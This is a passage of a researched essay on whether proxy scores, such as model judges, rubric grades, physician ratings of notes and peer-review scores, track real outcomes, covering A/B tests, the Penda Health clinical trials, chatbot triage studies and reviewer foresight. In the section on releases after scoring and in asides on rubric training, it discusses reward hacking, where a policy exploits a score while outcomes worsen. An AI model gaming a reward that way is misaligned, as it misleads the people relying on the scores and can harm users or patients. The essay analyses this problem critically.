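The result is weak evidence about judges in general, because this judge rated informativeness and readers clicked for other reasons. A headline that withholds the point can be uninformative and popular. A judge that rated how tempting a headline was might have done better. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) used data from the same archive to study models as substitutes for human readers. The models' raw responses recovered 39% of the effect on people, and adjusting them to human data recovered the rest. This finding concerns the size of an average effect, though, and doesn't show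 whether a model can predict which headlines will win.

### Other comparisons with live results

The most favourable published comparison comes from Nubank, a digital bank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes judges built for an agent that answers questions about undelivered bank cards. On the four checks with reported results, the judges matched the majority verdict of three analysts in 73% to 89% of cases. The bank then released ten versions of the agent to customers and compared each with a basic version that could only look up help articles or pass the customer to a person.

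Versions of Nubank's agent that failed fewer of the judges' checks had more satisfied customers. The two best versions reduced the failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction, measured by whether customers would recommend the service, by 37 points. A version that barely improved on the checks barely improved satisfaction. But the later versions could also do more, such as sending out a replacement card, which would please both judges and customers. Comparing ten versions with one weak starting point doesn't establish whether the judges' score could distinguish between two good agents. Nubank used the scores to drop unpromising versions, so nobody knows how customers would have rated those.

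Results from the bank's other agents suggest that the gain in satisfaction for a given improvement in score varies widely. An agent for overdue loans reduced failures by 3.5 points, and satisfaction rose by 40. An agent for credit limits reduced failures by 15 points on one check and 11 on another, and satisfaction rose by 4.5. The checks differed between agents, so these numbers are not strictly comparable, but a rule fitted to one agent would clearly mispredict satisfaction for another.

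Microsoft's work on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, is closer to rubric training because the company used a model judge's pass-or-fail verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a new model that replaced two older ones. The new model scored 82.3% on a test of completing several lines of code, against 75.9% for one of the older models. In a live experiment against both older models, users dismissed 12% more of the new model's suggestions, and 13% less suggested code was still in place after 30 seconds. Part of this reversal may be because the test result was compared with only one of the older models.

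Microsoft then ran the same model with four changes to the editor, such as not showing a suggestion again after the user had ignored it. Dismissals were 10% lower than with the older models, though this could be chance given how many measures the team examined. The amount of code kept was no longer clearly lower. A test of the model alone would have given the same score in both experiments.

Users also change what they write in response to a model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a fixed test gives every model the same prompts, while in live use the prompts depend on both the model and its users. A support agent that asks a good clarifying question gets a better second message from the customer, but a fixed set of test requests can't measure that improvement.

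Judges can agree closely with one another and still predict outcomes badly. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had Gemini 3 Flash predict the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots of the two versions of each web page. Its agreement with the results was barely above chance (kappa 0.14). Judges using different models or prompts agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.88 but with the results at only about 0.2. Fifteen human experts did no better than chance, despite moderate agreement among themselves (0.53). Squoosh, the company behind the study, sells this kind of prediction, so the poor result runs against its interest. It had hoped that the judge's most confident verdicts would be reliable, but in a follow-up on new tests, the 33 unanimous verdicts did slightly worse than chance, though the sample was too small to settle the question.

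The web-page result is a reason for caution about using expert agreement as the standard for rubric judges. It may apply less to medicine, because physicians have far more evidence about treatments than designers have about buttons.

Companies mostly use these scores to choose what to test. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that about 12% of the company's A/B tests end in the release of a change that helped, and it recommends judging changes first and then testing the promising ones live. A mistaken score can then lead to a wasted experiment or a missed improvement, but it doesn't put a harmful change in front of every user.

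### Losing sight of outcomes after release

If a company releases changes based on their scores alone, it stops collecting the evidence that justified the rule. It measures outcomes only for changes that score in the middle range, between −3.02 and +2.94 points in the support example. Changes above that range go to customers without anyone measuring their effects. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are consistent with any rate of harm among the changes released this way, from none to all of them.

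Reward hacking would do its damage above the release threshold, because the changes that exploit the score most successfully land there. Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each round. From the seventh round on, true score gains beyond 2 points slightly reduced the outcome instead of raising it. The company kept releasing about 19 changes a round, but 31% of them did no good or did harm, compared with the 10% it had agreed to tolerate. The distribution of scores hadn't changed, so monitoring the scores couldn't reveal the problem. Monitoring the changes that still went to A/B tests caught it in only 1.7% of runs.

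The remedy is to audit a random share of the changes that pass the threshold by running an A/B test on them. The choice is random because testing only the releases the team had doubts about would give a distorted picture of the rest. In the support example, audited releases should raise the share of problems solved by 0.38 points on average, and persistently lower results suggest that the link between score and outcome has broken. When the simulated company audited 40% of its releases, it detected the break in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after it began, and then went back to testing everything. This reduced the number of harmful releases after the break from 59 per run to 23.

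In the simulation, 2.5% of runs raised a false alarm before the break. Schultzberg does not determine the best audit rate. A company that releases few changes based on their scores would have to audit most of them to learn anything. The audit does not delay a release, because most users get the change while a small group keeps the old version.

However, an audit can't be completed until the outcome is known, which takes a week for the support agent but years for advice on blood pressure.

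## Whether better-graded medical decisions have helped patients

Some medical outcomes are known within days. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has used such outcomes to test whether care that physicians grade more highly leaves patients better off. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

In early 2025 Penda gave about half of its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult. Each time a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal shows a warning and a suggested action, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision, and the patient never sees the tool.

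### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its staff co-wrote it. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, used the written records to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. They scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

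Over the main seven weeks, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error about every 14 visits. These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, and about 60% did not answer. Among those who did, 4.3% of patients treated without the tool and 3.8% of those treated with it were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 96% of the patients reached felt better, even though physicians faulted the treatment in more than half of the visits without the tool.

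One weakness of the ratings is that two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. Another is that the physicians graded only the written record, so a clinician who listened to a child's chest but didn't write it down would lose marks. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study, notes averaged about 600 characters for clinicians with the tool and 490 for those without it. The longer notes may help explain why errors in history-taking fell most, by 32%, but they are a weaker explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions that the physicians also found.

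Model judges' ratings mostly showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings. There were 22% fewer treatment errors by GPT-4.1's ratings and 19% fewer by those of OpenAI's o3. A language model had already checked the same notes during the visit, so Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Penda had also told clinicians how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they compared with their colleagues. Clinicians with the tool eventually left a red alert unresolved in 20% of visits, against 40% in the group where it ran silently. Clinicians were thus working towards a model's score much as a policy does in training, although the physicians' ratings improved too.

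### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool's effect on patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without it. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who had learned from the tool could not set that knowledge aside when treating a patient without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

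The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported problem. The outcome therefore depends partly on expert opinion, but the experts knew what had happened to the patient.

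The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits, without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the notes. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool, at 0.77 times the odds without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a clear effect. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

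The reversal likely occurred because the two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. The following made-up example shows how this imbalance can hide a benefit.

| | Patients with the tool | Failures | Patients without the tool | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
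| Clinic with sicker patients | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 600 | 6 (1%) |
| Both | 1,200 | 31 (2.6%) | 1,000 | 22 (2.2%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most patients treated with it came from the clinic with sicker patients. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide to the Kenyan result, though it depends on a statistical model and its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

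Penda steered GPT-4o with written instructions and examples and did not train it on the physicians' ratings, so the trial provides little evidence about rubric training itself. It does test an assumption behind rubric training, that raising expert-graded quality also improves outcomes. A single trial gives only one pair of effects, here a clear gain in graded quality and an uncertain change in outcomes. This result is much milder than that of the arrhythmia trial, in which the surrogate improved but more patients died. The Penda trial is also an easier case than rubric training, because rubric training pushes a model towards higher grades.

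### What the trial could have detected

A natural reply is that the trial was too small to see a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. By the usual standards for trials, the number of patients needed in each group is about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. For a fall from 2% to 1%, this gives about 2,300. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional one provides less information. The researchers allowed for this by multiplying the number by 1.5. They also expected to lose touch with 10% of patients, and set a target of 9,000 in all.

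The formula divides by the square of the difference, so smaller benefits need far larger trials.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group, before clustering | Both groups, after clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 | 52,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.74% | 42,600 | 128,000 |

The middle row is close to the trial's adjusted estimate. With about 4,700 patients in each group and the same allowance for clustering, the trial had only about a 22% chance of detecting a benefit of that size. The last row assumes that treatment failures fall by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study. This is optimistic if many failures have nothing to do with the treatment, but could be too cautious if the tool mainly prevents the most serious errors.

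The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but its confidence interval excludes the halving it was designed to find. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Simulations in the trial paper found that it would take more than 100,000 to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death. Only 31 patients in the main analysis went to hospital or died, 14 with the tool and 17 without it.

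Many of the patients would also have recovered with either kind of care. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses pass on their own. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* and says that even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or referral on arrival, for whom a missed diagnosis could have mattered most.

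During the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool. The tool was running in the background and had produced several red alerts, hidden from the clinician, recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The researchers judged that the death might have been preventable if the clinician had seen and followed the alerts. An average over thousands of mild infections can hide the benefit of preventing a rare death, but one case can't show how often the tool would do so.

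The 14-day follow-up leaves out slower effects. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 285 patients during the trial, and treating them better might prevent a stroke years later. Unnecessary antibiotics can help resistant bacteria spread, often to people outside the trial.

Rewarding a model for outcomes that can be measured quickly can also encourage wrong decisions. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A developer who trained a model to keep patients from going elsewhere might teach it to recommend unnecessary drugs.

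Clinicians were also free to ignore the tool. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Because they often did not follow the advice fully, the trial is a weak test of how good it was. This is less of a problem for testing whether graded quality tracks outcomes, because the panel graded the notes after clinicians had decided what to do with the advice. If they had ignored all of it, the grades would not have improved either.

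But the tool also let clinicians copy its suggestions into the notes, so a treatment plan could earn a better grade without changing what the patient received. Measures of specific decisions don't rule this out. Among 315 patients with a fever, for example, the odds of correct antibiotic use with the tool were 0.86 times the odds without it, but the interval, 0.48 to 1.55, was too wide to show whether prescribing had improved or worsened.

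The tool's effect may also have looked smaller because the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, at nearly the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group may have already learned from the tool. Korom and colleagues had seen signs of such learning. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

### When people ask a chatbot themselves

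In the Kenyan clinics, trained clinicians used the model, whereas a member of the public who asks a chatbot has to decide what to tell it and how to interpret the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK did this. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

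When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition.

Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Across all the conversations, each model mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, well below its rate when given the full scenario, and many users then left that condition out of their final answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of them correct, and the conditions users chose were correct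 only slightly more often. Two users described a sudden, severe headache, typical of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Two common tests failed to predict these results. A model could score above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, made better decisions than the real participants, and their scores poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. Training a policy on a judge's scores for its answers, or on conversations with simulated patients, could miss the same failures.

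The study's participants were not ill, and a correct choice in an imagined emergency is only a step towards a better outcome. Bean and colleagues collected the data in late 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher scores on medical exams would not show that people make better decisions with them.

### Disputed tests of triage

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT Health judges how urgently someone needs care. OpenAI launched the service in January 2026 after developing it alongside HealthBench. The researchers wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48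 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

That figure comes from only four case descriptions, covering a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate set of 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke, the service never recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original versions of the same four descriptions to six other models. Under the original instructions, which required a single-letter answer, the models under-rated the urgency in 17% of responses. The figure was 21% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and again required a letter. When the models answered the original cases in ordinary prose,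 50% of responses counted as under-rating the urgency, but all of these had recommended same-day care, which the graders recorded as "within 24 to 48 hours".

The measured failure rate depended heavily on the answer format and on how graders sorted prose answers into categories. The same problem arises when a rubric judge has to decide whether "get seen today" meets a criterion for emergency care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results cast doubt on how far the 52% figure generalises but do not show that the service is safe.

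A more recent comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that on high-risk breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-rated the urgency in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested health chatbots designed for services in South Africa, Kenya and India through conversations with simulated users. The chatbots recognised emergencies but then backed off, a failure that a single question would not reveal and that measures of user satisfaction would have rewarded. Given the study by Bean and colleagues, this is worth checking with real users, who may behave differently.

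### Testing the training itself

None of these studies compared patients' outcomes under a rubric-trained model with outcomes under the same model without that training. The Kenyan trial compared care with and without a tool, Bean and colleagues compared models with people's usual sources, and the triage tests involved no patients.

Comparing a model with and without rubric training would be harder than the Kenyan trial, because two versions of a model will probably differ less than a tool and no tool. If the version without rubric training lowered treatment failure to 1.6% and rubric training lowered it further to 1.5%, a trial would need about 239,000 patients in each group before allowing for clustering. A trial in patients at greater risk would need fewer. If treatment fails in 20% of patients, detecting a fall to 16% takes only about 1,400 in each group, although the relative reduction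 is the same as in a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%.

A cheaper first step would be to repeat the experiment by Bean and colleagues with the two versions of the model. Detecting a rise in correct choices from 43% to 50% would take about 800 responses per version. The experiment would measure decisions about hypothetical illnesses, not actual health, but would show whether the longer, more complete answers that rubric training tends to produce help people choose the right care.

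## How well peer reviewers predict the later impact of research

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers and proposals for conferences, journals and funding agencies. Science has decades of records of these judgments, and databases count how often later work cites the results. A model judge of research plans usually imitates such reviewers, either by applying criteria they wrote or by learning from their past scores. If reviewers can't tell which work will matter, a judge that imitates them perfectly can't either. To do better, it would have to learn from something else, such as the citation counts and publication records that some researchers now use to train models.

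### Two committees, the same papers

Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, accepts about a quarter of submissions. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

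| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Chance that the other committee rejected an accepted paper | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Committees that accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate would have disagreed on 35% of them, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much. Disagreement fell to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a split as agreement if either committee had marked its decision as borderline. However, the 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and leaving those out raises disagreement to 27%.

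The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a spotlight and the other picked 25, but they had only three in common. A paper picked by one committee had an 89% chance of not being picked by the other, compared with 97% if both had chosen at random. These choices also depend on whether a paper will interest a broad audience, which may be more a matter of taste than its score is.

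Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated the same kind of disagreement from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The estimates range from 20% to 25% and show no clear trend, even though submissions grew 24-fold. They are probably a little low, since the method gave 22% for the NeurIPS 2021 papers that reached a decision, for which the experiment found 27%.

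Cortes and Lawrence also found that, after correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, about half the variation in the 2014 scores reflected an opinion that a paper's reviewers shared and half reflected one reviewer's own view. A judge trained on reviews could therefore predict impact somewhat better than the reviewers do. Suppose the shared opinion correlates with later impact at 0.4, and the individual views are unrelated to impact. One reviewer's score would then correlate with impact at 0.28, and the average of three reviewers at 0.35. A judge that had learned the shared opinion exactly would reach 0.40, because the individual views cancel out over many reviews, but training on more reviews would not raise the correlation further.

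Agreement between committees doesn't show that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly but choose badly because both pick the papers with the most references.

### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared its review scores with the logarithm of each paper's citations, which keeps a few highly cited papers from dominating the result. Among the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so they could not detect a link. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers to a later publication or an online copy. The correlation for these was 0.22, and one had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

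Reviewers in 2014 also said whether a paper might have a major impact, and their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. If so, a policy could learn to write clearly without having better ideas.

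Newer figures for accepted papers are similar. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) gives a correlation of 0.15 for 4,920 ICLR papers and 0.09 to 0.10 for NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023. *ReviewGuard* (2026) gives 0.18 for human ratings, but only among the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers in its data.

Reviewers and editors at medical journals also tend to favor papers that are later cited more, but they miss some of the most cited. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. Manuscripts with lower reviewer scores later drew fewer citations, whether or not the journals had accepted them. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review drew fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers.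 Yet the journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited manuscripts, 12 of them without review.

The 14 rejections are weak evidence that the journals chose worse than chance, since a journal that accepted one manuscript in 16 by lottery would reject all 14 about 40% of the time. Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014) quotes a news report that 772 of the manuscripts, or 77%, met at least one rejection without review. The share was 86% for the top 14, so editors turned away the future successes about as often as everything else, though 14 papers are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

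Rejection is some evidence that a paper is weaker. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts later received only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. If the rejections had been arbitrary, those manuscripts should have been cited about as often as other papers in the same journal.

### How selection shrinks a correlation

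Most of the low correlations were measured among accepted papers, which were chosen largely for their review scores. This selection narrows the range of scores, which lowers the correlation even if each extra point still predicts the same difference in later impact.

Suppose reviewers score twenty papers from 1 to 10, with two papers at each score. In each pair, luck gives one paper an impact 3 units above its score and the other an impact 3 units below it. One more point of score is therefore always worth one more unit of impact on average. The variance due to luck is 9, and

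correlation = standard deviation of scores ÷ √(variance of scores + 9)

| Papers compared | Variance of scores | Correlation with impact |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty | 8.25 | 0.69 |
| The sixteen rejected (scores 1 to 8) | 5.25 | 0.61 |
| The four accepted (scores 9 and 10) | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The reviewers are equally good in all three rows, but a researcher who had citation counts only for the accepted papers would conclude that the reviewers were nearly useless.

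Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, describe a test that the psychologist Thorndike developed to predict who would complete pilot training. Its scores correlated with success at 0.64, but the correlation was 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

The same reasoning gives a rough check on NeurIPS 2014. If scores and impact both follow bell curves and the conference accepts the top quarter by score, a correlation of 0.29 across all submissions would produce correlations of 0.22 among rejected papers and about 0.15 among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence found 0.22 and 0.05. Selection therefore explains much of the contrast between the two groups. The remaining gap could mean that reviewers have particular trouble telling good papers from outstanding ones, but it is small enough that chance could also explain it. The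 calculation also treats the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced as typical of all rejected papers, although the 584 they could not trace were probably weaker.

### Scores for research grants

Grant reviewing is closer to judging a research plan, because reviewers read a proposal before anyone has done the work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, gives each application a percentile score (lower is better) and mostly funds them in order of score.

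Danielle Li of Harvard University and Leila Agha of Boston University examined 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They left out unfunded applications because funding itself helps researchers publish, which would make reviewers look more accurate than they are. They compared grants from the same year and review panel, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. A score about 10 points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. So reviewers saw something in the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

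Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants that scored 20 or better, because by then the NIH rarely funded anything worse. Scores explained less than 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% led to no citations.

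Both results can be true. In the data of Fang and colleagues, a one-point difference in score corresponded to a difference of about 9.6 citations. Scores typically differed from the average by about 5.6 points, or 54 citations, but grants with the same score typically differed from one another by about 600 citations. A gain of 54 citations per grant is useful to an agency that funds thousands of grants, but it is too small compared with that variation to help much in predicting how one applicant's project will turn out.

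Rubric training is similar to the agency's situation, because a run averages over so many scored answers that even a weak link between scores and impact could push a policy in the right direction. But training also amplifies consistent biases in the scores, and these could outweigh that link.

The grant studies partly conflict with the idea that reviewers struggle most at the top. Li and Agha found that scores predicted highly cited papers best among the top-scored applications. Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better drew more citations than the rest, but found no such advantage for any score from 3 to 20. Grant reviewers may recognise a few exceptional proposals but have little basis for ranking the many good ones below them. Nobody can check whether they were right about the weakest proposals, because the NIH didn't fund them.

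Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs most of these reviews, object that none of this is a fair test. In 2007 and 2008, 97% of funded applications had scores in the best 30 percentiles. NIH staff chose the few weaker-scoring ones individually, often after negotiating changes to the plan, so the scores of those changed applications didn't describe the research that was carried out. A fair test would fund some projects at random across the whole range of scores, much like an audit of random releases, but the agency would have to pay for work that its reviewers expect to fail.

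### What citations capture and miss

A citation shows that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning. Citations are easy to count for thousands of papers, and they come from the whole field instead of a few reviewers. But Cortes and Lawrence note that citations don't measure use in industry, influence on public policy or public awareness.

Citations also don't show whether a finding is true. Lindner and Nakamura argue that researchers cite papers mainly to support their own case, so a study with a striking result attracts more citations than an equally relevant one that found little. They point to research in which even studies with more than 1,000 citations often failed to hold up. A reviewer who marked down an exciting but unreliable paper would therefore be scored as a poor predictor, and a judge that learned to predict citations perfectly might favour that paper.

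Citations are awkward as a training signal because they take years to accumulate. Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years for theirs, and some papers, known as sleeping beauties, go unnoticed for much longer. Counting after a year or two is more practical but gives more weight to how fashionable a topic is. If 1% of later papers on a topic cite a result, it gets 10 citations when 1,000 papers follow, while an equally good result on a topic with 10,000 later papers gets 100. Fang and colleagues note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, which can make newer grants look more productive than older ones. Comparing papers from the same year and field, as Li and Agha did, removes some of this distortion.

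Famous authors attract citations partly because they are famous. Publication in *The Lancet* also probably brings a paper readers it would not otherwise have had, so its citations are partly a result of the reviewers' decision. Comparing accepted papers with rejected ones can therefore make reviewers look better at predicting impact than they were.

### Recent tests of reviewers' foresight

Authors may know things about their papers that reviewers don't. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked researchers who had submitted several papers to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning to rank them. Among accepted papers, authors' top choices averaged 27.4 citations over 16 months and their bottom choices 13.8. Splitting the same authors' papers by final review score instead gave averages of 25.6 and 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

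A single paper accounts for much of that contrast. It drew 979 citations, and its authors had ranked it first, but reviewers gave it a 5 and scored the authors' other submissions higher. If each group holds about 280 papers, one per author, removing this paper leaves a gap of about 10 citations between the authors' top and bottom choices and about 11 between the papers with higher and lower review scores. The evidence from rejected papers is firmer because no single paper drove the difference. The authors' top and bottom choices averaged 12.4 and 6.4 citations, while the papers with higher and lower review scores averaged 10.0 and 9.2.

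Su and colleagues adjusted for self-citation and for how early a paper appeared online, but authors may also give more talks about the papers they like best, or build more of their later work on them. Authors' knowledge of their own papers' merits is also limited. In a 2021 survey by Beygelzimer and colleagues, co-authors disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time.

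In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026; not the Huang of *The Review Lottery*) replaced citation counts with a measure of how far a paper redirected later research, which compares the work a paper builds on with the work that builds on the paper. Across ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, review scores had essentially no correlation with this measure (at most 0.005 in either direction), and accepted and rejected papers scored about the same on it. This is limited evidence about reviewers, because the measure may miss real influence and would then show no link even if reviewers were excellent. It uses only citations between ICLR papers, recent papers have had little time to redirect anything, and it ranks one influential prize-winning paper on image generation in the bottom 27%.

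The reviewers in most of these studies saw a finished paper or a full proposal, whereas a judge of research plans may see only an idea. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested how well experts can judge a paper from its idea alone. They reduced 120 published management papers to short pitches that kept the research question and theory but left out the methods, results and names. 48 journal editors and editorial board members guessed which of four tiers of journal had published each paper. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and individual raters agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (kappa of 0.03 to 0.05).

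The tier of journal a paper appears in depends on the decisions of reviewers who had read its methods and results. The experts may have done poorly because they judge ideas badly, or because much of a paper's quality comes from how well the researchers carry out the idea. If the second explanation is right, a judge that reads only the plan lacks information it needs, however well it imitates experts.

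## Models trained to judge and propose research

Peer reviewers are better at spotting weak research than at picking out work that will matter. A developer who wants to train a model to propose research still needs a reward that can be calculated before anyone runs the experiments. Research groups have tried citation counts, the standing of the journal that accepted a paper, and rubrics that a model extracts from published papers.

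### Rubrics from published papers

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick read each source paper and wrote up to three research goals, each describing the problem as it stood before the researchers solved it. For each goal, it wrote 15 rubric criteria and a summary of the paper's own solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the best goal from each paper and cut its rubric to ten criteria. The machine-learning set has 6,872 training goals, all from papers accepted at leading conferences.

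In one example, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some criteria repeat the goal, such as the requirement that the method run without human help. Others come from what the researchers did later. One requires the method to decide when to stop revising by comparing successive versions of the documentation. A plan with a fixed number of revisions might work equally well but would fail that criterion. The rubrics therefore favour the solution that one team found, but this is probably a minor fault, because experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

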